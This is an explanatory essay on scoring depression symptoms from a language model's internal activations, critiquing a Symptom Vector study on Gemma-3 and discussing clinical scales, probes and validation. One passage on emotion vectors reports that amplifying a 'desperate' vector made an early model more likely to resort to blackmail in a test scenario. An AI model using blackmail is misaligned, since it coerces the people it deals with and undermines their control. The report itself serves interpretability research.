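# Reading Mental Health Symptoms from a Language Model's Activations: What Clinical Trust Would Require

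## What is read from a language model, and what clinicians measure

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. A program that does this well enough can also answer questions, and researchers have begun asking such programs how depressed a patient is, based on what the patient says or writes. Researchers usually take a score or a label from the model's written answer, a method called output-based assessment.

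A newer proposal is to score symptoms from a model's internal numbers instead of its written answer. Before a model writes anything, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, some of which carry information about the symptoms described in the text. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, computed symptom scores directly from these numbers in Gemma-3-27B-PT, a Google model that anyone can download. Such a score is a readout. Whether a clinician should rely on one depends partly on what the numbers are and partly on what measures clinicians already have.

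### From text to activations

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it on. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

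$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ is the output of a step known as attention and $f$ is the output of a feed-forward step. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the vector for "down" in "I feel down" can end up quite different from the one in "I sat down". The feed-forward step works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the written answer comes from choosing tokens one at a time.

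An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. This is why a researcher can look for a symptom at an intermediate layer.

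Gemma-3-27B-PT has 62 layers, and its stream holds 5,376 numbers per token. Zhu and colleagues recorded the stream at 63 points, before the first layer and after each layer, so a sentence of 20 tokens yields about 6.8 million numbers. To reduce this, they chose one layer and averaged over the tokens, leaving one vector of 5,376 numbers for each passage.

Researchers look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all 5,376 positions that goes up when a text describes, say, poor sleep. They have no reason to expect any single position to track sleep by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior.

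### Directions and probes

The simplest way to find a direction is to use averages. A researcher collects texts that describe the symptom and texts that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

To score a new text, the researcher projects its activation onto the direction $w$, which means multiplying the two position by position and adding up the products. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses this method to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones and describes it as training-free, since it involves no fitting beyond the two averages. Zhu and colleagues' Symptom Vector is just the average activation for texts describing one group of symptoms, with nothing subtracted.

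The alternative is to train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts a label from an activation. A common choice is logistic regression, which adjusts its weights so that its predictions fit all the training labels as closely as possible. The score is again a weighted sum.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two texts about sleepless nights have the activations (2, 0) and (6, 4), and two texts about other matters have (0, 0) and (4, 4). The group averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, 0). Projection onto this direction gives the sleepless texts scores of 4 and 12, and the others 0 and 8. A cut-off of 6, halfway between the groups' average scores, misses the sleepless text at 4 and flags the unrelated one at 8. A probe trained on the same four texts would learn weights in the ratio 1 to −1, which give both sleepless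 texts a score of 2 and both of the others 0. Subtracting the averages discards the second number because its average is the same in both groups. But the second number tracks something unrelated to sleeplessness that also raises the first number, so subtracting the second number from the first removes that effect.

The two methods often find similar directions in real models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.99 in one model and 0.98 in another for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The 0.80 came from the model whose honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. This fits the explanation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) that the averages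 reflect only the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression uses every example and can find a better dividing line when the centres alone don't show where the groups divide. Both methods will detect whatever separates the two sets of texts, whether or not that is the symptom.

### Three meanings of "internal state"

The唯 statement "the model's internal state shows depression" can refer to three largely unrelated things. It can mean the patient's condition, such as the low mood or broken sleep that a clinician wants to know about, the model's representation of the symptoms described in a text, or some emotion-like state of the model itself. The proposal to read symptoms from activations uses the model's representation of a text as evidence about the patient, and does not depend on whether models have emotions.

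A text can describe symptoms without any patient having them. Zhu and colleagues tested their vectors on 423 excerpts, 172 of them from a textbook, the *Handbook of Depression*. One of these, lightly rewritten, includes the words "they exhibit cognitive deficits and biased processing of emotional material." Patients may also have symptoms they don't report. The HAM-D, a standard rating scale, gives its highest score on the insight item to a patient who "denies being ill at all", and a readout of that patient's words might detect little.

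Work on emotion-like states in the model uses much the same tools, which adds to the confusion. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and extracted a vector for each emotion. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Anthropic calls such states "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour, and says the findings leave open whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubts that these states function as emotions do, because they alter the output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in biological systems.

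The same vector can represent an emotion in the text a model reads and in the character the model plays. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active while the model processed an executive's desperate emails, and then came to represent the desperation of the model's own character as it composed a reply. In a live chat, a high score on a distress direction might therefore come from the patient's message or from the model's side of the conversation, so anyone building a symptom readout would have to keep the two sets of tokens separate. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by passing finished excerpts through the model without having it generate a reply.

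In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between using models to assess people, using them to simulate people, and assessing the models themselves, and warn that each needs different standards of evidence. A symptom readout is meant to assess people, so it is natural to compare it with the instruments clinicians use to do this.

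### What clinicians use

Patients fill in the PHQ-9 themselves. Its nine questions match the nine symptoms of major depression in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. These include low mood, loss of interest, problems with sleep, appetite and concentration, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Patients rate how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) start mild depression at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20, partly because clinicians would find those numbers easy to remember. The answers can also point to a diagnosis of major depression if the patient has at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Thoughts of death or self-harm count toward the five however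 rare they are. The clinician still has to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania.

A clinician scores the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D) in 20 to 30 minutes. The original version has 17 items about the past week and a maximum score of 52. According to the commentary printed with one copy of the form, *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011), a score of 7 or less counts as normal or as remission, and clinical trials usually require a score of at least 20 for entry. Trials also use the scale to track change. For example, *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of a Smartphone App–Led Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* counted a drop of at least half in the score as a response to treatment.

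The HAM-D is an imperfect measure of depression severity. Max Hamilton published it in 1960 to grade severity in hospital patients already diagnosed with depression. Many versions have appeared since, and *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) reports that authors rarely make clear which one they used. A critical review, *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, concludes that the items need at least a complete overhaul. If a readout disagrees with a HAM-D score, the readout is not necessarily wrong.

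The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) is shorter, with ten items that a trained clinician rates from 0 to 6 after an interview about the past week. The maximum total is 60, and a higher total means more severe depression. The form, *Montgomery and Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)*, describes the even-numbered ratings. For example, a 4 for sleep means sleep broken or shortened by at least two hours.

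Both clinician-rated scales draw on observations that a transcript doesn't record. The MADRS has one item for the sadness a patient reports and another for the sadness that shows in speech, face and posture. On the HAM-D, the clinician scores agitation by watching for fidgeting or hand-wringing, and scores slowness partly by how hard the interview is to conduct. A language model that receives only the words can detect these signs only where the words reflect them.

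All three instruments produce a number, whereas a structured diagnostic interview produces a diagnosis. A trained professional asks set questions tied to the diagnostic criteria and decides whether the patient meets them. The best-known example is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). Psychiatric researchers usually use such an interview as the reference standard against which they judge a new test. To check the PHQ-9, Kroenke and colleagues had a clinical psychologist or a senior psychiatric social worker telephone 580 patients within 48 hours after they filled in the form. The interviewers combined the SCID's overview with diagnostic questions from an older instrument, and they did not know the patients' PHQ-9 scores.

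### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a clinician looking at a positive result wants to know.

In the telephone study, the positive predictive value was much lower than the sensitivity and specificity. The interviewers found major depression in 41 of the 580 patients. Of these, 36 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a sensitivity of 88%, and 472 of the other 539 patients scored below 10, a specificity of 88%. But only 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had major depression, a positive predictive value of 35%. (About half of the other 67 had some lesser depressive disorder.) The positive predictive value was low because only 7% of the sample had major depression.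 If half the patients had had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of 88%.

Those figures all depend on the cut-off, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the example with four texts, projection gave the sleepless texts 4 and 12 and the others 0 and 8. There are four ways to pair a sleepless text with one of the others, and the sleepless text scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. The probe's scores give an AUC of 1. The PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.95 with the telephone interview as the reference.

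Interpreting an AUC requires knowing what the scores ranked. Kroenke and colleagues ranked patients, some of whom had major depression, while Zhu and colleagues ranked excerpts, which were either passages about depression or people's descriptions of happy moments. Telling gloomy text from cheerful text is probably easier than telling which patients are ill, and success at the first task does not guarantee success at the second.

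### Trust that evidence warrants

Zhu and colleagues write that clinical trust suffers because so little is known about how models represent depression. They do not define clinical trust, which could mean a clinician's feeling of confidence or reliance warranted by evidence. The second is the sense that matters for patients. It requires good grounds for thinking a score accurate enough for the purpose for which a clinician acts on it. A clinician's confidence is not evidence of that accuracy, since a chart that divides a patient's speech into mood, bodily and suicidality scores may well make a tool feel transparent even if the scores are wrong.

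Warrant also depends on how a score is used. A PHQ-9 score of 12 is a good reason to ask a patient more questions, but a poor reason to give a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues say that their method's agreement with clinicians' labels is not the same as clinical validity, that they have not checked the scores against diagnoses or treatment response, and that no one should treat the method as a clinical instrument.

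People disagree about what would justify clinicians' trust in a readout of symptoms from a model's activations. Zhu and colleagues argue that a symptom signal visible inside the model gives clinicians a better basis for trust than the model's written answer. Others reply that trust should come from tested performance on patients, whether or not anyone can see how the tool works. A third group considers a readout a psychological test and argues that its makers should provide the same evidence of reliability and validity as the makers of any other test. A fourth group thinks society should restrict machine inference of people's mental states, even when the inference is accurate.

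## The case for reading symptoms from a model's activations

People with the same diagnosis of depression can have very different symptoms. In STAR*D, a large American treatment study, 3,703 patients who met the same diagnostic criteria had 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among them. Zhu and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford, begin with this figure. Patients' own descriptions preserve this variety, most of which is hidden by a total score on the PHQ-9 or the HAM-D, and a language model can process those descriptions whole.

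Zhu and colleagues propose scoring each symptom from a language model's activations instead of asking the model to rate it. They argue that most existing systems return a diagnostic label or a total, and that a model's answers are a poor guide to its internals (they cite evidence that GPT-4 gives suicidality less weight than experts do). If the activations already separate low mood, poor sleep and suicidal thoughts, a researcher can compute a score for each with a fixed formula. They offer these scores as a way around the opacity that they think holds back clinical trust. They also hope to compare the scores with brain scans and EEG recordings, follow patients over time, and use the vectors used for scoring to make models respond more safely to vulnerable people.

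A fixed formula has advantages over a written answer. It always gives the same passage the same scores, while a written answer can change with the wording of the question. The formula is also linear, so a passage's score is exactly the average of its tokens' scores. A developer could therefore highlight the words that pushed a score up, although Zhu and colleagues don't report trying this.

### From word scales to emotion directions

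The method comes from research on single words. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. To make a scale of size, they subtracted the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge" and averaged the differences. Projecting the vectors for animals onto this scale put the animals in order of size. They called the technique semantic projection.

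Researchers ran 52 tests, each pairing a category with a feature, and compared the results with ratings from 25 people per test. The median correlation was 0.47. The highest was 0.94, for ranking first names from male to female, and the lowest was −0.15, for ranking cities by cost.

Grand and colleagues' method depended on using both ends of the scale. When they projected words onto one end alone, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "big" presumably contains much besides size, and subtracting "small" removes much of it. This subtraction is hard to apply to symptoms because a term like "somatic symptoms" has no natural opposite. Zhu and colleagues use one-ended averages anyway and rely on a later correction to separate them.

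Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar line in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, a direction running from negative to positive sentiment. To test whether the models use it, they paired film-review phrases of opposite sentiment, ran one phrase through a model, and replaced only the part of its activation along the sentiment direction with the value from the other phrase. A direction they had trained for this purpose reversed the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5% of pairs, compared with 17.4% for the difference between average activations for positive and negative text, and 0.6% for a random direction.

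Later studies examined which layers of a model hold such information. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found sentiment easiest to detect in the middle layers of Meta's LLaMA models, and specific emotions such as joy and anger in earlier layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also places the processing of emotion in particular layers, across several families of models. Researchers have not settled how much a single direction can capture. According to *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), one direction may not fully capture even sentiment, since the direction researchers find can vary with their data and how they train the probe.

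Anthropic took two precautions with its emotion vectors that Zhu and colleagues did not take with theirs. It subtracted the average activation across all the emotions, which removes whatever stories about feelings have in common. It also removed from each vector the main ways activations vary across emotionally neutral text, because things unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the scores.

### Building the Symptom Vectors

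Zhu and colleagues took their descriptions of symptoms from six sources: the DSM-5, the ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's manual of diagnoses), the HAM-D, the MADRS, the PHQ-9 and PROCEED (a list of outcomes that patients said mattered to them). They divided the sources into 51 excerpts, with 16 from the HAM-D and only three from the DSM-5. One psychiatrist among the authors assigned each excerpt to a group, a second reviewed the assignments, and the two settled any disagreements by discussion.

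The excerpts fall into three symptom groups. The mood group has 19 excerpts and covers depressed mood, loss of interest, guilt and poor concentration. The somatic group has 24 and covers appetite, sleep, fatigue and slowed or restless movement. The suicidality group has only eight and covers everything from passive wishes for death to active plans.

In a pilot run, the activations for PROCEED differed from those for every other source, whatever the symptom, because PROCEED consists of bullet points and the activations reflected that format. To remove this effect, Zhu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4, rewrite every excerpt as a description of a third person, and they checked the results. For example, a HAM-D entry on early waking, with ratings from "absent" to "frequent", became a sentence about a person who wakes in the early hours and can't get back to sleep. The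 rewriting removed the severity ratings along with the formatting, so nothing in the vectors links a given score to mild or severe illness.

They ran the rewritten excerpts through Gemma-3-27B-PT, the version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, because they thought safety training might distort how the model represents depression. They also discarded the activation for the marker at the start of each text, since it can be abnormally large.

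Next they had to choose a layer. At each of the 63 recording points they measured the distance between every pair of excerpts and computed a statistic called pseudo-F, the core of a test known as PERMANOVA:

$$\text{pseudo-}F = \frac{\text{between-group variation}/(g-1)}{\text{within-group variation}/(n-g)}$$

Here $g$ is the number of groups (3) and $n$ is the number of excerpts (51). A high value means the groups lie far apart compared with the scatter within each group. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, the test shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high.

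Pseudo-F can also rise because one group is more scattered than the others. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, PERMDISP, which checks whether the groups differ in spread, and excluded every layer where it found a significant difference. Among the remaining layers, the highest pseudo-F was 6.91, at layer 21, about a third of the way through the model. Shuffled labels produced far lower values (P = 0.0002). A pseudo-F of 6.91 here means that the three groups accounted for about 22% of the variation among the excerpts, so most of the variation was unrelated to symptom group.

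The choice of layer 21 is reasonable but not clear-cut. Of the eight distance measures tested, three peaked there and five peaked between layers 35 and 40. The researchers preferred layer 21 because the PERMDISP test found no sign of unequal spread there (P values of 0.43 to 0.65), whereas most of the later peaks only just passed. But with eight suicidality excerpts, the test could easily miss a real difference. The three measures that peaked at layer 21 all respond to the length of an activation as well as its direction, and the measures that ignore length all peaked at later layers.

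At layer 21 they averaged the activations for each group, which gave the three Symptom Vectors.

### Separating vectors that nearly coincide

The three vectors are almost parallel because each is an average over English prose about an unwell person, and these averages have most of their content in common. Projecting any new passage onto the three vectors would therefore give nearly equal results.

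Zhu and colleagues deal with this by asking what mixture of the three vectors comes closest to the passage. Let $c(x)$ be the average activation of passage $x$, and let $V$ be the matrix with the three Symptom Vectors as its rows. The scores are

$$\beta(x) = G^{+}\,V\,c(x), \qquad G = VV^{\top}$$

The product $Vc(x)$ contains the three ordinary projections, up to scale. The Gram matrix $G$ measures how much the Symptom Vectors overlap. Multiplying by its pseudoinverse, $G^{+}$, corrects for this overlap and gives three coefficients, one each for mood, somatic symptoms and suicidality.

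Two vectors in two dimensions are enough to show what the correction does. Take $v_1 = (1, 0.1)$ and $v_2 = (1, -0.1)$, and a passage at $(1, 0.05)$. Multiplying position by position and adding gives 1.005 for the first vector and 0.995 for the second, which hardly distinguishes them. The Gram matrix and its inverse are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 25.25 & -24.75 \\ -24.75 & 25.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

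so the first coefficient is 25.25 × 1.005 − 24.75 × 0.995 = 0.75, and the second works out at 0.25. One can check the answer directly, since three quarters of $v_1$ plus one quarter of $v_2$ is exactly $(1, 0.05)$. The correction has recovered a difference that the plain products almost hid.

It also magnifies small changes. If the passage moves to $(1, 0.08)$, the plain products become 1.008 and 0.992, but the coefficients become 0.9 and 0.1. A shift of 0.03, about 3% of the passage's length, changes each coefficient by 0.15. If a quirk of wording caused the shift, the scores would still show a change in symptoms.

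The usual measure of this sensitivity is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $G$. It is 100 in the example and 14,612 for the real Symptom Vectors.

The pseudoinverse does not by itself fix this near-singularity, although Zhu and colleagues present it as the remedy. The pseudoinverse of an invertible matrix is just its inverse. The two differ only if $G$ is exactly singular or if the software treats its smallest eigenvalue as zero, which by default happens only at eigenvalue ratios far more extreme than 1 to 14,612. A computer can invert such a matrix accurately enough, but the scores still respond strongly to small differences between texts. If the three vectors have roughly equal lengths, a 1% change in a passage's activation, in the most sensitive direction, moves the three coefficients by a combined distance of about 0.7, which is larger than most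 of the gaps between symptom groups in the results.

One way to reduce the sensitivity is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $G$ before inverting it, which steadies the scores but introduces some bias. Another is to subtract the part the vectors share first, as Anthropic did. In the example, the average of the two vectors is $(1, 0)$, and subtracting it from everything leaves $(0, 0.1)$, $(0, -0.1)$ and a passage at $(0, 0.05)$, which is on the side of $v_1$. Subtraction alone would not make a 0.03 shift matter less, but it would make it easier to see that the scores depend on small differences.

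### Down the columns and across the rows

Zhu and colleagues then scored 423 new passages, 141 for each symptom group, that they had not used to build the vectors. The passages came from William Styron's memoir *Darkness Visible*, the *Handbook of Depression* and ReDSM5, a set of Reddit posts. The table gives the median of each coefficient, with the lower and upper quartiles in parentheses. The first three rows cover the 51 excerpts used to build the vectors, and the last three cover the new passages.

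| Text and its label | Passages | Mood score | Somatic score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, mood | 19 | 0.77 (0.49 to 1.14) | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.20) | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.30) |
| Instruments, somatic | 24 | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.27) | 0.14 (−0.14 to 0.38) |
| Instruments, suicidality | 8 | −0.05 (−0.27 to 0.09) | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.08) | 0.96 (0.86 to 1.34) |
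| New passages, mood | 141 | −0.08 (−0.33 to 0.15) | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| New passages, somatic | 141 | −0.64 (−1.04 to −0.33) | 0.74 (0.61 to 0.88) | 0.91 (0.58 to 1.28) |
| New passages, suicidality | 141 | −0.74 (−1.30 to −0.28) | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.46) | 1.40 (0.95 to 1.89) |

Zhu and colleagues compare the medians within each column of the table. In every column, the group whose label matches the score has the highest median, for both the instruments and the new passages. For example, somatic passages have a median somatic score of 0.74, compared with 0.34 for suicidality passages and 0.22 for mood passages. The instrument rows are only a consistency check, because the vectors came from those same excerpts. The real test is the new passages, which the vectors pass when the table is read by column.

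A clinician would read the table across its rows, because they have one patient's words and want to know which symptoms those words describe. Read this way, the results for the new passages look much worse. Mood passages score −0.08 on mood and 0.85 on suicidality. Somatic passages also score higher on suicidality (0.91) than on somatic symptoms. Suicidality has the highest median score in all three groups, so a chart of these scores would suggest suicidal thoughts in a typical textbook paragraph about poor concentration.

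Much of this looks like a baseline shift that could be corrected. Subtracting the average of the three new-passage medians in each column from every median in that column puts the matching symptom first in every row. Mood passages, for example, then score 0.41 on mood, −0.21 on somatic symptoms and −0.20 on suicidality. But this baseline comes from a particular mixture of memoir, textbook and Reddit passages. A recorded therapy session would probably need a different baseline, which nobody has yet measured.

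The three medians in each row add up to about 1: 0.99 for the new mood passages, 1.01 for the somatic passages and 1.00 for the suicidality passages. Medians don't have to add up as individual scores do, but this pattern is unlikely to be an accident. It arises because each Symptom Vector is a large common part plus a small part of its own, and a new passage contains roughly the same common part. A mixture of the three vectors can reproduce one copy of that part only if the coefficients add up to about 1. The coefficients in the two-dimensional example also add up to 1 (0.75 and 0.25, then 0.9 and 0.1).

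The three scores depend on each other. They behave like shares of a fixed total, except that a share can be negative, so any two scores nearly determine the third. Zhu and colleagues call the coefficients "decorrelated" and say that each reflects the unique contribution of one symptom group. The correction accounts for the overlap between the vectors, but it can't make the scores uncorrelated across passages. If three varying scores always add up to 1, at least one pair must be negatively correlated.

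The suicidality passages have a median mood score of −0.74, although people who write about wanting to die usually describe low mood as well. Because these passages have high suicidality scores, their other two scores must be low in total, and this pushes the mood score down. The mood score therefore measures how much more a passage resembles the mood descriptions than the other two kinds, not how much low mood it contains. If a patient developed suicidal thoughts while remaining just as sad, their mood could appear to have improved.

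The labels also overlap with the sources. Zhu and colleagues kept every passage from the two books and added Reddit posts until the three groups were the same size:

| Source | Mood | Somatic | Suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darkness Visible* | 33 | 11 | 13 |
| *Handbook of Depression* | 108 | 42 | 22 |
| Reddit posts | 0 | 88 | 106 |

None of the mood passages came from Reddit, but 62% of the somatic passages and 75% of the suicidality passages did. From mood to somatic to suicidality passages, the median suicidality score rises from 0.85 to 0.91 to 1.40, and the median mood score falls from −0.08 to −0.64 to −0.74. A score that detected only whether a text came from Reddit could rank the three groups the same way on both axes. Rewriting everything in the third person with correct grammar reduces the differences in style, but Reddit posts still differ from textbook prose in subject,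 vocabulary and length. PROCEED's bullet points had already shown that the activations could separate sources regardless of symptoms.

Reddit content is a weaker explanation for the somatic scores, which are highest for the somatic passages even though the suicidality passages contain more Reddit posts. These scores are the best evidence in the study that at least one of the vectors tracks its intended symptoms.

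Ranking the groups separately within *Darkness Visible* and within the *Handbook* would do much to settle the matter. The two books supply 229 passages between them, and each book has passages with all three labels. Zhu and colleagues don't report results by source, but they have released their code and vectors, so others could run this check after assembling the copyrighted passages themselves.

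The labels are less independent than the paper's phrase "independent clinician annotation" might suggest. The authors labelled the book passages with the same two-person procedure they had used for the instruments. The Reddit labels do come from an outside source, *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025), for which a licensed psychologist marked the sentences in 1,484 posts that showed or contradicted any of the nine DSM-5 symptoms. In both cases the label describes what a passage is about, and nobody examined the person who wrote it.

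### Telling depressive text from happy text

The Symptom Vectors have no way to register that a text contains no symptoms. If a passage about a shopping trip shares the common part, its three coefficients will also add up to about 1. Zhu and colleagues recognize that scoring such text would be meaningless, and they propose to screen passages first with a Depression Vector:

$$v_{\text{depression}} = \frac{v_{\text{mood}} + v_{\text{somatic}} + v_{\text{suicidality}}}{3} - \bar{h}_{\text{positive}}$$

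The last term is the average activation for nine passages of positive writing, including poems by Li Bai, fiction by Tolstoy, a speech by Kennedy and part of the U.S. Constitution. A passage's Depression Score is the cosine similarity between its average activation and the Depression Vector. Unlike the Symptom Vectors, the Depression Vector has two ends, as Grand and colleagues would recommend.

For the test, they compared the 423 new depression passages with 423 entries from HappyDB, which Asai, Evensen and colleagues (2018) built by asking online workers what had made them happy in the last 24 hours or the last three months. The AUC was 0.789.

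Almost all the scores fall in a narrow range, between 0.18 and 0.25, with medians of 0.229 for the depression passages and 0.218 for the happy moments. Even the nine positive passages have a median of 0.197, so a score above zero doesn't indicate whether a text is depressive. The two happy moments with the highest scores were, after rewriting, "Their sore throat cleared up" and "They went shopping." Zhu and colleagues accept that the score separates the two collections on average but can't reliably classify a single passage. However, their two-stage procedure depends on a screen, which has to classify single passages.

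The comparison was also easy, because HappyDB consists of happy events by design and the test included no neutral text or text by people who were sad but not depressed. A vector that only distinguished unpleasant from pleasant subjects might do just as well. A clinician would want to distinguish depression from grief, worry about money or a bad week, and an AUC measured against happy moments doesn't show whether the vector can do that.

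Length could also have helped distinguish the depression passages from the happy ones. Happy moments average about 20 words, while the Reddit posts that Bao and colleagues collected average 295. Zhu and colleagues describe adding posts to their collection, and if they used whole posts, many of the depression passages were several times as long as the happy ones. A long passage's average activation can differ from a short one's for reasons unrelated to mood.

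The 392 ReDSM5 posts in which the psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom would have been a better control. They come from the same website as the posts with symptoms, and earlier annotators had flagged them for possible signs of depression. They would not be a perfect control, since their most typical words suggest games and hobbies, but they would prevent the vector from succeeding merely by separating Reddit text from HappyDB text.

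Independent evidence suggests that directions for depression and sentiment overlap. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the 20 leading directions for each of sentiment, expressions of depression and political leaning in five language models. They measured the overlap between each pair of sets on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Depending on the model, depression overlapped with sentiment by 0.22 to 0.33 and with political leaning by 0.04 to 0.18. The overlap with sentiment was larger at every layer they recorded.

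An overlap of a third leaves room for something specific to depression, but how much of it researchers find depends on what they compare depression with. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues distinguish a contrast between opposites, such as a glowing review and a scathing one, from a contrast between presence and absence, such as a glowing review and a statement of the film's running time. The two contrasts produce different directions. The Depression Vector contrasts illness with joy, so it was likely to pick up pleasantness in general. Zhu and colleagues themselves call it a gate for emotional valence, meaning how positive or negative a text is.

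### Instrument wording and instrument validity

Zhu and colleagues stress that their descriptions come from validated clinical instruments. This gives the vectors sensible content, since psychiatrists have long agreed that these are the symptoms to ask about, but it doesn't make the scores valid. Kroenke and colleagues validated the PHQ-9 as a whole procedure, from the patient's answers to the total score. A vector made from the wording of the questions involves no patient, two-week period or total score.

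*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It scores traits such as confidence in one's own abilities by projection onto an axis, which defines a direction in language. The score indicates how strongly a text expresses the trait, but researchers still have to infer the trait itself.

Researchers can build an axis from an instrument's wording and then validate the scores against patients' answers. In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) made one axis from the items of the CES-D, a 20-question depression scale, by subtracting the average for items such as "I felt depressed" from the average for items such as "I felt happy". They then scored what 145 people had written about their state over the past two weeks and compared the scores with those people's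 PHQ-9 and CES-D totals. When they scored free text sentence by sentence and took the mean, the correlation with the PHQ-9 was 0.76, after correction for the questionnaire's measurement error.

Zhu and colleagues completed only the first step. They have no patients' questionnaire scores to compare with Symptom Vector scores, so they have no evidence on whether people with higher Symptom Vector scores are more depressed. Luongo and colleagues show that this comparison is feasible with a modest sample, but they used a smaller model made for comparing the meanings of sentences, so their result doesn't transfer to the residual stream of Gemma-3.

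They call this lack of validation their most important limitation and list three others. They merged nine symptoms into three groups to have enough excerpts in each, which works against their aim of preserving detail. They studied only one model. A second language model rewrote every passage, which may have introduced bias even though they reviewed the edits. They add that a detector of suicide risk based on activations would raise problems of false alarms, consent and surveillance.

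Their proposed next steps follow from these limits. They want larger clinical collections to build a vector for each symptom, and they want to repeat the search for the best layer in models of other families and sizes. They want to calibrate the scores to an absolute scale of severity that stays stable over time, so that a clinician could compare a patient's scores from March and June. They also want to test whether the mood and somatic scores correspond to different patterns of brain activity. Calibration is the most urgent step for clinical use. It will probably require changes to the formula as well as more data, because a score that falls whenever another rises can't measure severity.

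## The case for trusting tested performance instead of visible internals

Critics of explainable AI think seeing a tool's internals adds little, and they would put tests on patients ahead of everything else Zhu and colleagues propose. By their standard, a readout or a model's written answer would have to closely match patients' MADRS scores in one clinic after another before anyone trusted it. A readout that did so would deserve trust even if nobody could say why it worked.

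### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Convincing theories, meanwhile, have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene to prevent it, but they developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

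Those who draw a lesson for AI from this history argue roughly as follows:

1. Doctors' knowledge of causes is patchy, so a plausible account of why a tool works is weak evidence that it does.
2. Tests on patients can show that a tool works even when nobody can explain it.
3. Clinicians who choose a less accurate tool because they find it easier to understand will miss more illness and order more needless tests.
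4. So clinicians should rely on tools that researchers have tested for the task at hand, and nobody should require every medical AI system to be explainable.

Some writers call a preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend such systems against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

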